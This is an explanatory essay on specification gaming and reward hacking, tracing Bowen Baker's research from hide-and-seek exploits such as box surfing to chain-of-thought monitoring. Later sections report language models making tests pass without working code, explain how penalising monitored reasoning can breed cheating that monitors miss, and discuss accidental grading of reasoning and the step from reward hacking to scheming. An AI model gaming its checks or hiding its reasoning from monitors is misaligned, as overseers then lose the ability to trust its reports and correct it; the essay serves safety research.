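# Bowen Baker's research and what it shows about specification gaming

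## What is specification gaming, and what has Bowen Baker worked on?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as written while missing what its author wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, compare it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers without learning anything. By then they had collected about 60 cases from AI research.

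Bowen Baker is a research scientist at OpenAI. He helped lead a 2019 project in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek exploited the physics of their world. He now studies language models that cheat at their tasks and ways to catch them.

### Rewards and proxies

Many known cases of specification gaming come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and occasionally receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) gives the example of a chess program that starts with random moves and soon learns to protect its king without a programmer writing that rule.

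The reward is the only description of the task that the agent gets. This does little harm in chess, because the designers want the agent to win and a computer can check who won. In most jobs the real goal is harder to measure, so the designer usually has to reward a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the goal, and hope that it still does once training starts to push the proxy up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low. The designer presumably cared about the battery but did not include it in the reward function.

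The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race a boat around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress. When OpenAI trained an agent on the game in 2016, the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

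The learning algorithm worked here, since it scored more points than people do. The mistake was assuming that a player with a high score would also finish the race. That assumption is safe for human players, because nearly all of them try to finish.

Krakovna and colleagues class the CoastRunners targets as a case of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it can start learning before it reaches the goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. A known way to prevent this is to make the shaping rewards "potential-based". The designer assigns every position on the course a value, such as its distance along the track, and rewards the agent at each move by the change in that value. A boat that circles back to where it began then earns no net reward (leaving aside any discount on later rewards), because it loses on the way back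 whatever it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave the boat new rewards on every lap.

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2022. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises it, a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Let P(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, earns, and let T(π) be the reward it would earn if the designer had rewarded the real goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that P(B) > P(A) while T(B) < T(A). In the boat example, A finishes the race and B circles in the lagoon. According to the textbook, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by this standard. But the condition is weak, because it requires only that a policy like B exists, not that any given training run will find it.

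Usage of the terms varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. It is more useful to reserve "reward hacking" for RL agents that get high reward without doing the intended task, and to use "specification gaming" for any system that meets a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

### Three faults that look alike

An agent may fail at its task because its scoring rule is wrong, its environment is flawed or it lacks skill. These causes can be hard to tell apart by watching the agent, and each needs a different fix.

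Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm, like the boat, had a wrong scoring rule. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly hard, the agent earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. To fix the rule, the designers would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to leave out such a condition and not notice until an agent exploits it.

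In other cases the scoring rule is reasonable, but the agent uses a strategy that depends on a flaw in the simulator or test setup. This is called an environment exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. OpenAI said in its announcement of the hide-and-seek work that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. *AI Finds A Way* describes the usual repair as fixing the bug or enforcing a constraint that everyone had taken for granted.

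Krakovna and colleagues argue that environment exploits still matter outside the simulator, even though the real world has no physics bugs. In their view, the problem with the sliding robot was a false assumption about the physics, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who sets an AI system to optimise city traffic may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

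The line between a bad score and a bad environment is blurry, because the score and the environment together define the task. A designer could stop the sliding robot by fixing the simulator's physics or by deducting points for sliding. The distinction is still useful because someone who only rereads the reward function will not find a bug in the simulator.

Plain incompetence is different from both. An incompetent agent fails at the task and also earns little reward, so its designers may have specified the task correctly. It needs more training, a larger model or a better starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measure of success separately from the training reward, and comparing the two can help distinguish incompetence from gaming. If both are low, the agent lacks skill. If reward climbs while real performance stalls or falls, the agent is probably gaming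 the reward. But designers often use a proxy precisely because they have no good measure of real success, and then they can't make this comparison.

### The same ingenuity, welcome or not

Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on the specification, not the learning algorithm. They point out that for someone building better learning algorithms, it is good news when an agent exploits a loophole, because the agent has found a new way to do exactly what the objective required. Their example of welcome ingenuity is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. AlphaGo found it through the same kind of search that leads an agent to flip the Lego block. An unforeseen way to win was welcome because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win and had specified winning, whereas the designers of the Lego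 task wanted a stack but had specified a height.

Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. That seems right, because the distinction depends on what the designers intended, and designers have not always decided what they intend about a strategy they never imagined. This problem arises with Baker's hide-and-seek agents.

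### Baker's career

Baker earned degrees in physics, electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. His master's research used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. An agent chose the layers of an image classifier one at a time and gradually found designs that worked better. He says in The Neuron's interview *OpenAI Researcher Explains How AI Hides Its Thinking (w/ OpenAI’s Bowen Baker)* (January 2026) that he started at OpenAI in late 2017.

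He began on the robotics team, which taught a robot hand to turn objects in its fingers. The team trained the controlling network entirely in simulation and randomised physical properties such as friction so that the skill would carry over to the physical hand. Randomising also removes some of the reward for environment exploits that rely on one simulator's quirks, which would be useless on a real hand. He then moved to OpenAI's Multi-Agent team, which published the hide-and-seek work in 2019. In a 2020 paper that he wrote alone, Baker studied social dilemmas, in which selfish agents typically do badly. He made each agent's reward depend on the others' by random and uncertain amounts, and found that reciprocity and team formation emerged.

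Baker switched to safety research about three years before the interview, around the start of 2023, because, he says, the stakes had risen. Since then he has studied whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, and has worked on monitoring models' actions and written reasoning.

Apart from the 2020 paper, Baker's main projects were team efforts. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes who did what in the hide-and-seek project. Baker, Bob McGrew and Igor Mordatch conceived the project and guided it throughout. Baker built the first version of the environment and saw the first sequence of skills emerge, and Ingmar Kanitscheider got the first results on tool use. The paper has three other authors.

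Baker describes his early aim as building systems that improve themselves. On his website, in a text from about 2020, he lists an interest in "environments that allow for unbounded learning". The hide-and-seek paper gives a matching motive. When an agent trains alone on a fixed task, the task description limits what it can learn, and once it has solved the task there is little left to gain. Competition was meant to lift that limit. This work did not begin as a study of loopholes, so reading Baker's whole career as one investigation of specification gaming is an interpretation made with hindsight. It is useful because the same problem keeps turning up in work with quite different goals.

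### Learning Minecraft from video

Between his hide-and-seek and safety work, Baker worked on training agents from human demonstrations. Clark and Amodei had suggested this approach in 2016 so the designer would not have to write a reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied it on a large scale to the building game Minecraft, but to get around the problem of exploration. To collect one wooden log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that presses it at random half the time will do this with a probability of (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion, and until it succeeds, it has no reward to learn from.

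Online Minecraft videos don't show which keys the player pressed. So the team paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of this data to train a model that infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. That model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second model learned to imitate the players in it. The second model could chop down trees and make planks, and it occasionally made a crafting table (0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors). Human players do nothing in about 35 percent of frames, but early versions of this second model did nothing in more than 95 percent, until the team deleted idle frames from the training data.

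In the last stage, Baker and colleagues went back to a designed reward. To get the imitator to make a diamond pickaxe, they fine-tuned it with RL and rewarded it for each item along the way, with smaller rewards for items needed in bulk and larger ones for items near the end. This is reward shaping again, like the boat's targets. They also penalised the model for straying from its imitated behaviour, because without that penalty it lost skills before it needed them. With an extra round of imitation on early-game videos, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games, compared with 12 percent for human players who set out to make one. An agent trained by RL alone was a clear case of incompetence: it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

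### Why models misbehave, according to Baker

In the January 2026 interview, Baker says models misbehave either because they are not yet capable enough to do what people ask or because training rewarded the wrong thing. He expects scale to fix the lack of capability.

The Minecraft results give that expectation some support, since only the model trained on the most video made stone tools. But when an agent is rewarded for the wrong thing, whether through a bad scoring rule or an exploit in the environment, more skill gives it no reason to stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions language models that learn to write long explanations because the model scoring them associates length with quality. If the scoring stays the same, a larger model will probably pad its explanations too.

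Habits of this kind can also outlast the training that produced them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during RL training from specification gaming by a model already in use, which may no longer be receiving rewards. It tests for the latter in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar example of such gaming. This behaviour may often start as reward hacking, in which case it would fall under Baker's category of training that rewarded the wrong thing.

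## What did the hide-and-seek agents exploit, and what have others concluded from it?

Baker and colleagues simulated the hide-and-seek arena with a physics engine called MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms that differed from game to game. An agent could push itself in any direction, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that only its own team could unlock it.

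A game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each of the other 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and -1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. If the hiders stayed hidden for the first 44 scored steps and a seeker then kept one of them in view until the end, each hider would score 44 - 100 = -56 and each seeker +56. The only other item in the score was a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

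### From running away to box surfing

The two teams trained by playing against each other, so each new strategy on one side gave the other a new problem to solve. Researchers call this an autocurriculum. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a fort that the seekers could not enter. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were using their preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

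Baker and his colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' fort. The team called this box surfing. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their fort, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine.

Surfing worked because the designers had made the agents move by applying a force directly to their own bodies, even when they weren't on the ground. Grabbing an object tied the agent to it, so an agent that stood on a box, held it and pushed itself forward took the box along. A person can't do this with a crate, because people walk by pushing against the floor.

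The hiders' defence only partly worked. Their reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Pairs locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

### The other exploits

The technology site Packt Hub lists three more exploits from OpenAI's announcement. In one, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it forever. *AI Finds A Way* explains that early versions of the arena had no boundary, so the hiders could use their head start to grab a wall and carry it off as a shield, and the seekers never caught up. The team responded by adding walls around the arena and a penalty for leaving it, which is one of the two items in the final score. Packt Hub lists endless running as a rare behavior, while *AI Finds A Way* describes it as a strategy that always won. These accounts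 can both be true if the strategy emerged in few training runs.

The other two exploits involved ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

### How much training it took

How far the agents got depended heavily on the batch size, which here means the number of ten-step stretches of play that the learning algorithm uses for one round of updates. With the default batch of 64,000 and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. (The rounder figures above imply about 110 million games.) With a batch of 32,000, they needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, they did not reach ramp defence within the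 number of games that OpenAI allotted.

The agents' progress depended on the training method as well as the amount of training. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how well each situation is likely to turn out, and the agents learn from its estimates. Baker and colleagues normally gave the critic information about the whole arena. When they limited it to what an agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

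These experiments measured how long agents took to reach ramp defence, a legitimate strategy, so they don't directly show how scale affects the discovery of exploits. But the two are connected, because until the hiders lock the ramps away, a seeker can get into a fort by moving a ramp and has little reason to surf. A team with a smaller computing budget could have built the same arena, seen forts and perhaps ramp use, and never learned that its movement rule could be exploited.

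The number of stages also depended on which parts of the game varied. With random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even when the researchers cut the game to one agent per side and a fixed set of seven boxes. Without the walls, games between teams of one to three reached four stages, and games with one agent per side reached only two. In most of those two-stage games, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

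Unlike the robot-hand team, the hide-and-seek researchers did not randomise the physics. They varied the layout, objects and teams but kept the same movement rule in every game, so surfing was always available to a seeker that had learned it.

### The food-protection game

Baker and colleagues also tried several variants of the game. In one, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while hidden, and they learned to build their fort around the food. The team then based the score only on food, hoping that more direct competition would push the hiders to build something large and complex.

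This food-protection game had three hiders, two seekers, seven long boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a square in the middle of the arena. For each pellet a seeker collected, the seekers gained 3 points and the hiders lost 3. The game lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, the preparation phase. In the last 60, the hiders could not move and the seekers were free to collect food. After the preparation phase, hiders also lost a point for being too close to the outer wall, a penalty meant to keep them near the food.

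After about 70 billion samples (single steps of experience), the hiders had learned to find the seekers during the preparation phase, push them into a corner and box them in. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close off the corner without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers could not escape. The designers had expected a big fort covering as much of the food as possible, but it never appeared.

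The team then changed the penalty for being near the wall:

| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Samples before trapping appeared | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase only | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before closing the trap |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | They stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

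Trapping emerged every time. This shows how a penalty on one part of a strategy can slow its discovery and change its details while the strategy remains the best one available. Walling in two seekers takes far less building than walling in 50 pellets, and it protects the food just as well. The result isn't quite a test of whether penalties can stop an exploit, because the designers introduced the penalty for another purpose and never penalised trapping itself.

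Trapping also didn't require a bug in the physics. The designers froze the seekers for the first half of the game but left them movable, and no rule prevented hiders from pushing them.

### Changing whose reward counts

Baker tried a different kind of change to the reward in his 2020 paper on social dilemmas, *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Baker's version, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets -2. Selfish RL agents that play the game repeatedly usually end up defecting every time.

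Baker's method gives each agent a share in the others' rewards during training. Agent i receives the sum over all agents j of T(i,j) × r(j), where r(j) is what agent j earned in the game and the weights T(i,j) add up to 1 for each agent i. Against a cooperator, an agent that puts a weight of 0.6 on its own reward and 0.4 on its partner's gets 2 for cooperating and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (-2) = 1.6 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0.6 × (-2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it should now cooperate whatever its partner does.

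An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, however, and Baker wanted agents that could respond to their particular partner. So he drew new weights for every game and showed each agent only a noisy version of them, with a different amount of noise for each agent. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behaviour. Baker hypothesized that this would teach agents to react to one another.

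To test it, he removed the sharing and the noise and had the trained agents play the original selfish game. They cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. When he instead trained agents in teams that shared reward equally, with no uncertainty about the teams, reciprocity never emerged. In a three-player version, the agents also considered how an opponent had treated others before they had played it themselves, but they tracked reputations much less reliably over longer stretches.

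Baker's hardest test was a physical world called Oasis, which had enough food for only two of its three agents. Agents earned reward for staying alive. After training with uncertain preferences, agents died less often overall, but a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in a game because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Baker was looking for team formation and considered this a promising sign of it, but a designer who wanted all three agents to get along would have been less satisfied.

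He concedes that the method is no "silver bullet", and he tried it only with small groups. The paper is relevant to loopholes mainly as a comparison with hide-and-seek. In both cases agents learned elaborate behaviour that the reward didn't specify, but in the social preferences work Baker redesigned the training rewards to encourage a particular behaviour.

### Is box surfing specification gaming?

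Box surfing fits the usual definitions of specification gaming less well than the boat in CoastRunners does, though it is often described as AI cheating. The boat scored more points but failed to finish the race, whereas a seeker that surfs into a fort scores more points and also finds the hiders, as seekers are supposed to do. If the goal is to win at hide-and-seek, the score tracked that goal well.

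The designers also wanted competition in the game to produce skills like those people use in the physical world, and surfing a box by pushing on one's own body is not such a skill. *AI Finds A Way* describes their intentions the same way and lists the case under weaknesses of the environment, separately from its examples of flawed rewards.

Some writers don't separate the two. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match the designer's preferences, and counts bugs in the training environment among the subtler misspecifications. By that standard, surfing would be reward hacking if the designers did not want it.

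It is hard to say whether the team objected to surfing. Baker told Quanta Magazine that they had not expected it but that "it was exciting when it did" happen. In a Twitter post reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI advertised agents that used tools "to break our simulated physics". Yet in their paper, Baker and his colleagues list surfing, along with endless running, as an example of "unwanted behaviors" and call for research on how to build environments without them. They also count surfing as the fifth of six stages, and the sixth is a defence against it, so they would probably have reported only four stages if they had fixed the movement rule beforehand.

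Surfing is clearly an environment exploit, but it is specification gaming only in the broadest sense and a poor example of reward hacking. Endless running is a better example of reward hacking, because the hiders received full reward while hide-and-seek effectively stopped.

### What the sceptics doubted

Outside researchers were divided when the work came out, mostly over whether it was an advance. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he was "rather skeptical about its usefulness". He pointed out that AI systems had already invented new strategies in the video games Dota and StarCraft, and he saw no groundbreaking methods in this project. That is a fair criticism of its novelty, and Baker and colleagues say that they used standard algorithms. But it doesn't weaken the exploits as evidence, because exploits that turn up under ordinary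 methods are, if anything, more worrying than ones that require unusual methods.

Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart thought projects like this one left their goal unclear. The aim could be to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can do with animals, or to produce agents that can also solve problems they have never met before, as people and higher animals can.

The team's own tests give some reason to take his question seriously. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained on exploring for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five, but only slightly. On building a shelter around an object, which seems very similar to what hiders do, they learned a little more slowly than agents with no earlier training. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents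 from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later ones. What the agents had learned about boxes was tied closely to the game. Baker said they were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

A seeker can learn surfing without understanding physics or knowing that it is breaking a rule, as long as it plays enough games for the right sequence of actions to happen and earn reward.

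### What alignment writers infer

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses hide-and-seek to support his argument that an advanced AI system that plans in pursuit of a flawed objective would tend to seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defends a version of "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Carlsmith offers hide-and-seek as a rudimentary existing example, because both teams learned to control boxes and ramps although neither was directly rewarded for it. He adds that the hiders had no obvious use for the ramps themselves and locked them away because the seekers could use them. He suggests that a similar dynamic could arise between AI systems and people.

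Carlsmith acknowledges that the environment is very simple, that it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents, and that the designers were not trying to discourage them from seizing objects. The second caveat seems the most serious, because his argument concerns systems that foresee that power will be useful, and these agents could have learned to lock ramps by trial and error over a hundred million games. The example also covers few goals. Hide-and-seek has one pair of opposed goals, and the food-protection game adds another. Agents learned to use boxes in that game too, but the same designers built both games and put the boxes in them.

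The wider thesis is also disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including formal theorems about power-seeking, do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. The hide-and-seek results can't establish that version either, because keeping a ramp away from an opponent is very far from permanently disempowering humanity.

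*AI Finds A Way*, co-written by the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna, draws a lesson closer to what the experiment showed. It infers from the repeated exploits that designing an environment is often iterative, with agents finding another flaw after designers fix one. The history of the arena supports this. The paper also suggests, from its wider set of cases, that designers can rely less on ordinary constraints as optimisers become more capable. Hide-and-seek gives this some support, because the seekers' surfing emerged only after more than three times as many games as the hiders' ramp defence. But a collection of surprising anecdotes leaves out the cases where a capable optimiser stayed within the rules, so it can't show how often constraints fail.

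## Can oversight make up for a flawed reward?

The hide-and-seek team could spot box surfing by watching a game. Watching isn't enough when a model does work that overseers can't follow, and Baker has spent much of his time in safety research on this problem.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model to stand in for people who know less than the AI system they are training. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured the result like this:

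performance gap recovered = (student - weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling - weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered (72 - 60) / (80 - 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A result of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means the faulty labels did not lower its score.

Students usually outperformed their supervisors. When the team also encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is probably because the large model had already learned most of what it needed from huge amounts of text, so it only needed the labels to identify the task. But students recovered much less of the gap when they had to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and developers use such predictions as a reward when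 training chatbots.

This offers limited hope for fixing a flawed reward. A student can learn despite scattered mistakes, but a flawed reward tends to be wrong consistently. If a set of software tests accepts a fake solution once, it will probably accept it every time, and a strong student can learn that pattern very well.

Developers now often have AI graders score a model's actions against a written specification. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this can work very well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how the model generalises from them. As an example, Pachocki cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

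Pachocki says there is still no satisfactory theory of generalisation, so he thinks OpenAI's ability to check its alignment methods is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet for checking them has been to read what models write while they think, which is the approach Baker now works on.

### Reading the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor is a second model that reads those steps, or the first model's actions, and flags misbehaviour. In the January 2026 interview with The Neuron, Baker describes a monitor that read a frontier model's reasoning during training. It flagged many coding tasks in which the model had made the tests pass without writing working code.

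Baker expects the reasoning to reveal more than the output because training rewards the output for looking good. A program that passes its tests can look fine to a grader whether or not it works. If nobody scores the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly by making it look innocent. Pachocki gives the same reason and says it influenced the design of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI hid that model's reasoning from users mainly to reduce the pressure to clean it up, and partly to stop competitors from training on it.

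Tomek Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds a reason based on how the models work. They are transformers, neural networks that pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each word they write. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through the words the model writes, so on a hard enough problem the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. Korbak also says that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to.

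The first of these arguments covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak thinks critics overstate how misleading written reasoning is because they often test it on easy problems, where the model doesn't need it. This is a reasonable defence for complicated cheating, but a model may not need much reasoning to fake a simple test result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends monitoring written reasoning as one of several layers of defence.

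A monitor also doesn't repair the reward. In Baker's coding example, any program that passed the tests still scored well, and someone had to decide what to do about the flagged cases. One option is to fix the tests. Subtracting points whenever the monitor flags a case is quicker but much riskier.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Baker warns that penalising a model for bad thoughts can remove the thoughts without removing the behaviour.

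A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests. The tasks are hard, so honest work earns 0.4 on average, while cheating earns 0.95. The developers add a monitor that catches cheating with probability d, and they subtract 1 point each time it does. Cheating now earns 0.95 - d on average, so it earns less than honest work if d is above 0.55.

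If the monitor catches 70 percent of cheating, cheating earns a reward of only 0.25, less than honesty earns. But if the model finds a way to cheat that is caught only 30 percent of the time, it earns 0.65, more than honesty earns. Training can therefore favour either honesty or cheating that is harder to catch. Which one the model finds first depends on what it happens to try.

Doubling the penalty would lower the break-even point to 0.275, but it would also double what the model gains from each drop in detection. Making the model better at honest work would not increase that gain. If honest attempts earned 0.8, cheating would earn less than honest work whenever detection exceeded 0.15. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks the model can rarely do properly, which are often also the hardest for people to check.

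Once a monitor's output counts towards the reward, the monitor is part of the specification, and anything it fails to detect is a loophole. Similarly, the hiders in the food-protection game responded to a penalty by trapping the seekers in a different way.

Rewards on reasoning don't always do this kind of damage. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives a framework for telling harmful rewards from helpful ones. A reward is helpful when the easiest way for a model to write high-scoring reasoning is to do the task properly, which also improves its answer. The framework's predictions held up in experiments on two tasks, one involving hidden flaws in code and the other tracking a series of coin flips. Both are much simpler than training a frontier model, where developers may not know in advance which kind of reward they have.

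### The monitorability tax

Baker would rather leave the reasoning alone and accept some loss of performance to keep it readable. He calls this loss a "monitorability tax". In the interview he argues that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be safer than a bigger model. A smaller model can do less reasoning without writing it out, so more of its work has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it.

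The Neuron describes the tax as giving up raw performance for safety and transparency. Part of the tax is extra computation, because a model that writes more takes longer and costs more to run. On the hardest tasks, extra thinking may not be enough to match the larger model, in which case the developer also loses capability. A company that accepts the tax may be competing with others that don't.

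Baker also says in the interview that OpenAI largely avoids shaping its models' reasoning. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI graders had seen that reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning) reports that this happened in part of the training for several recent models, and that the graders' scores fed into the reward. For one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 percent of the training attempts. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training.

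OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did not substantially affect monitorability. Its main reasons were that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that a measure of monitorability from a December 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare but important effects. If the model's reasoning mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts and the grader penalized it, this would involve only about 15 in every million attempts (the review says 150, apparently an arithmetic error). The average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn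 to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had made models suppress this kind of statement at about 3 percent.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than any released model's training had, and the reasoning did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but pointed out that a habit of occasionally admitting to bad goals might disappear faster than a general style of writing.

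Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before anyone noticed. An earlier, smaller error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

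Both companies intended not to grade the reasoning, so these accidents show that companies also need a way to check that they are following their own policies. Even if they followed them perfectly, the reasoning might not stay monitorable. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor, and that rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning. It thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

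### How far does the rule go?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) generalised the warning about penalising thoughts. He argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tool they use to inspect that method. Doing so, in his view, teaches the model to defeat the tool, so developers lose sight of its thinking just when they most need to see it.

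The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Mowshowitz quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog blocks the training signal from reaching the chain of thought and says there is no more optimisation pressure on it. "But there is still selection pressure," Toad replies. Suppose a training environment has ten loopholes and the monitor reveals eight of them. If the developers fix those eight, any remaining cheating will use the two that the monitor missed. The developers will have selected for cheating that the monitor misses, even though they never penalised anything in the chain of thought.

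Taken literally, the rule would forbid developers from acting on anything a monitor flags, which would make the monitor useless. A more workable version would consider how much pressure a change puts on the model's reasoning. Fixing a broken test removes the reward for that exploit and puts only slight, indirect pressure on the reasoning, whereas penalizing bad thoughts applies pressure at every training step.

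Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it would probably be better not to train against the reasoning, but worried that people were treating this as a panacea. He said that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose to keep its deception out of its reasoning. This danger differs from the one in the toy calculation, where training directly rewards concealment. Leaving the reasoning alone removes that incentive, but a model could still have other reasons to hide something.

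Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought the 2025 findings showed that misalignment probably doesn't come from a model being "evil", since the model had just found a better, unintended way to reach its goal. He also thought it was a fairly small step from reward hacking to scheming, in which a model hides that its goals differ from its developers'. The first point fits the boat and the Lego arm well. The second is more speculative, because a model can learn to cheat on tests without having any lasting goal to protect.

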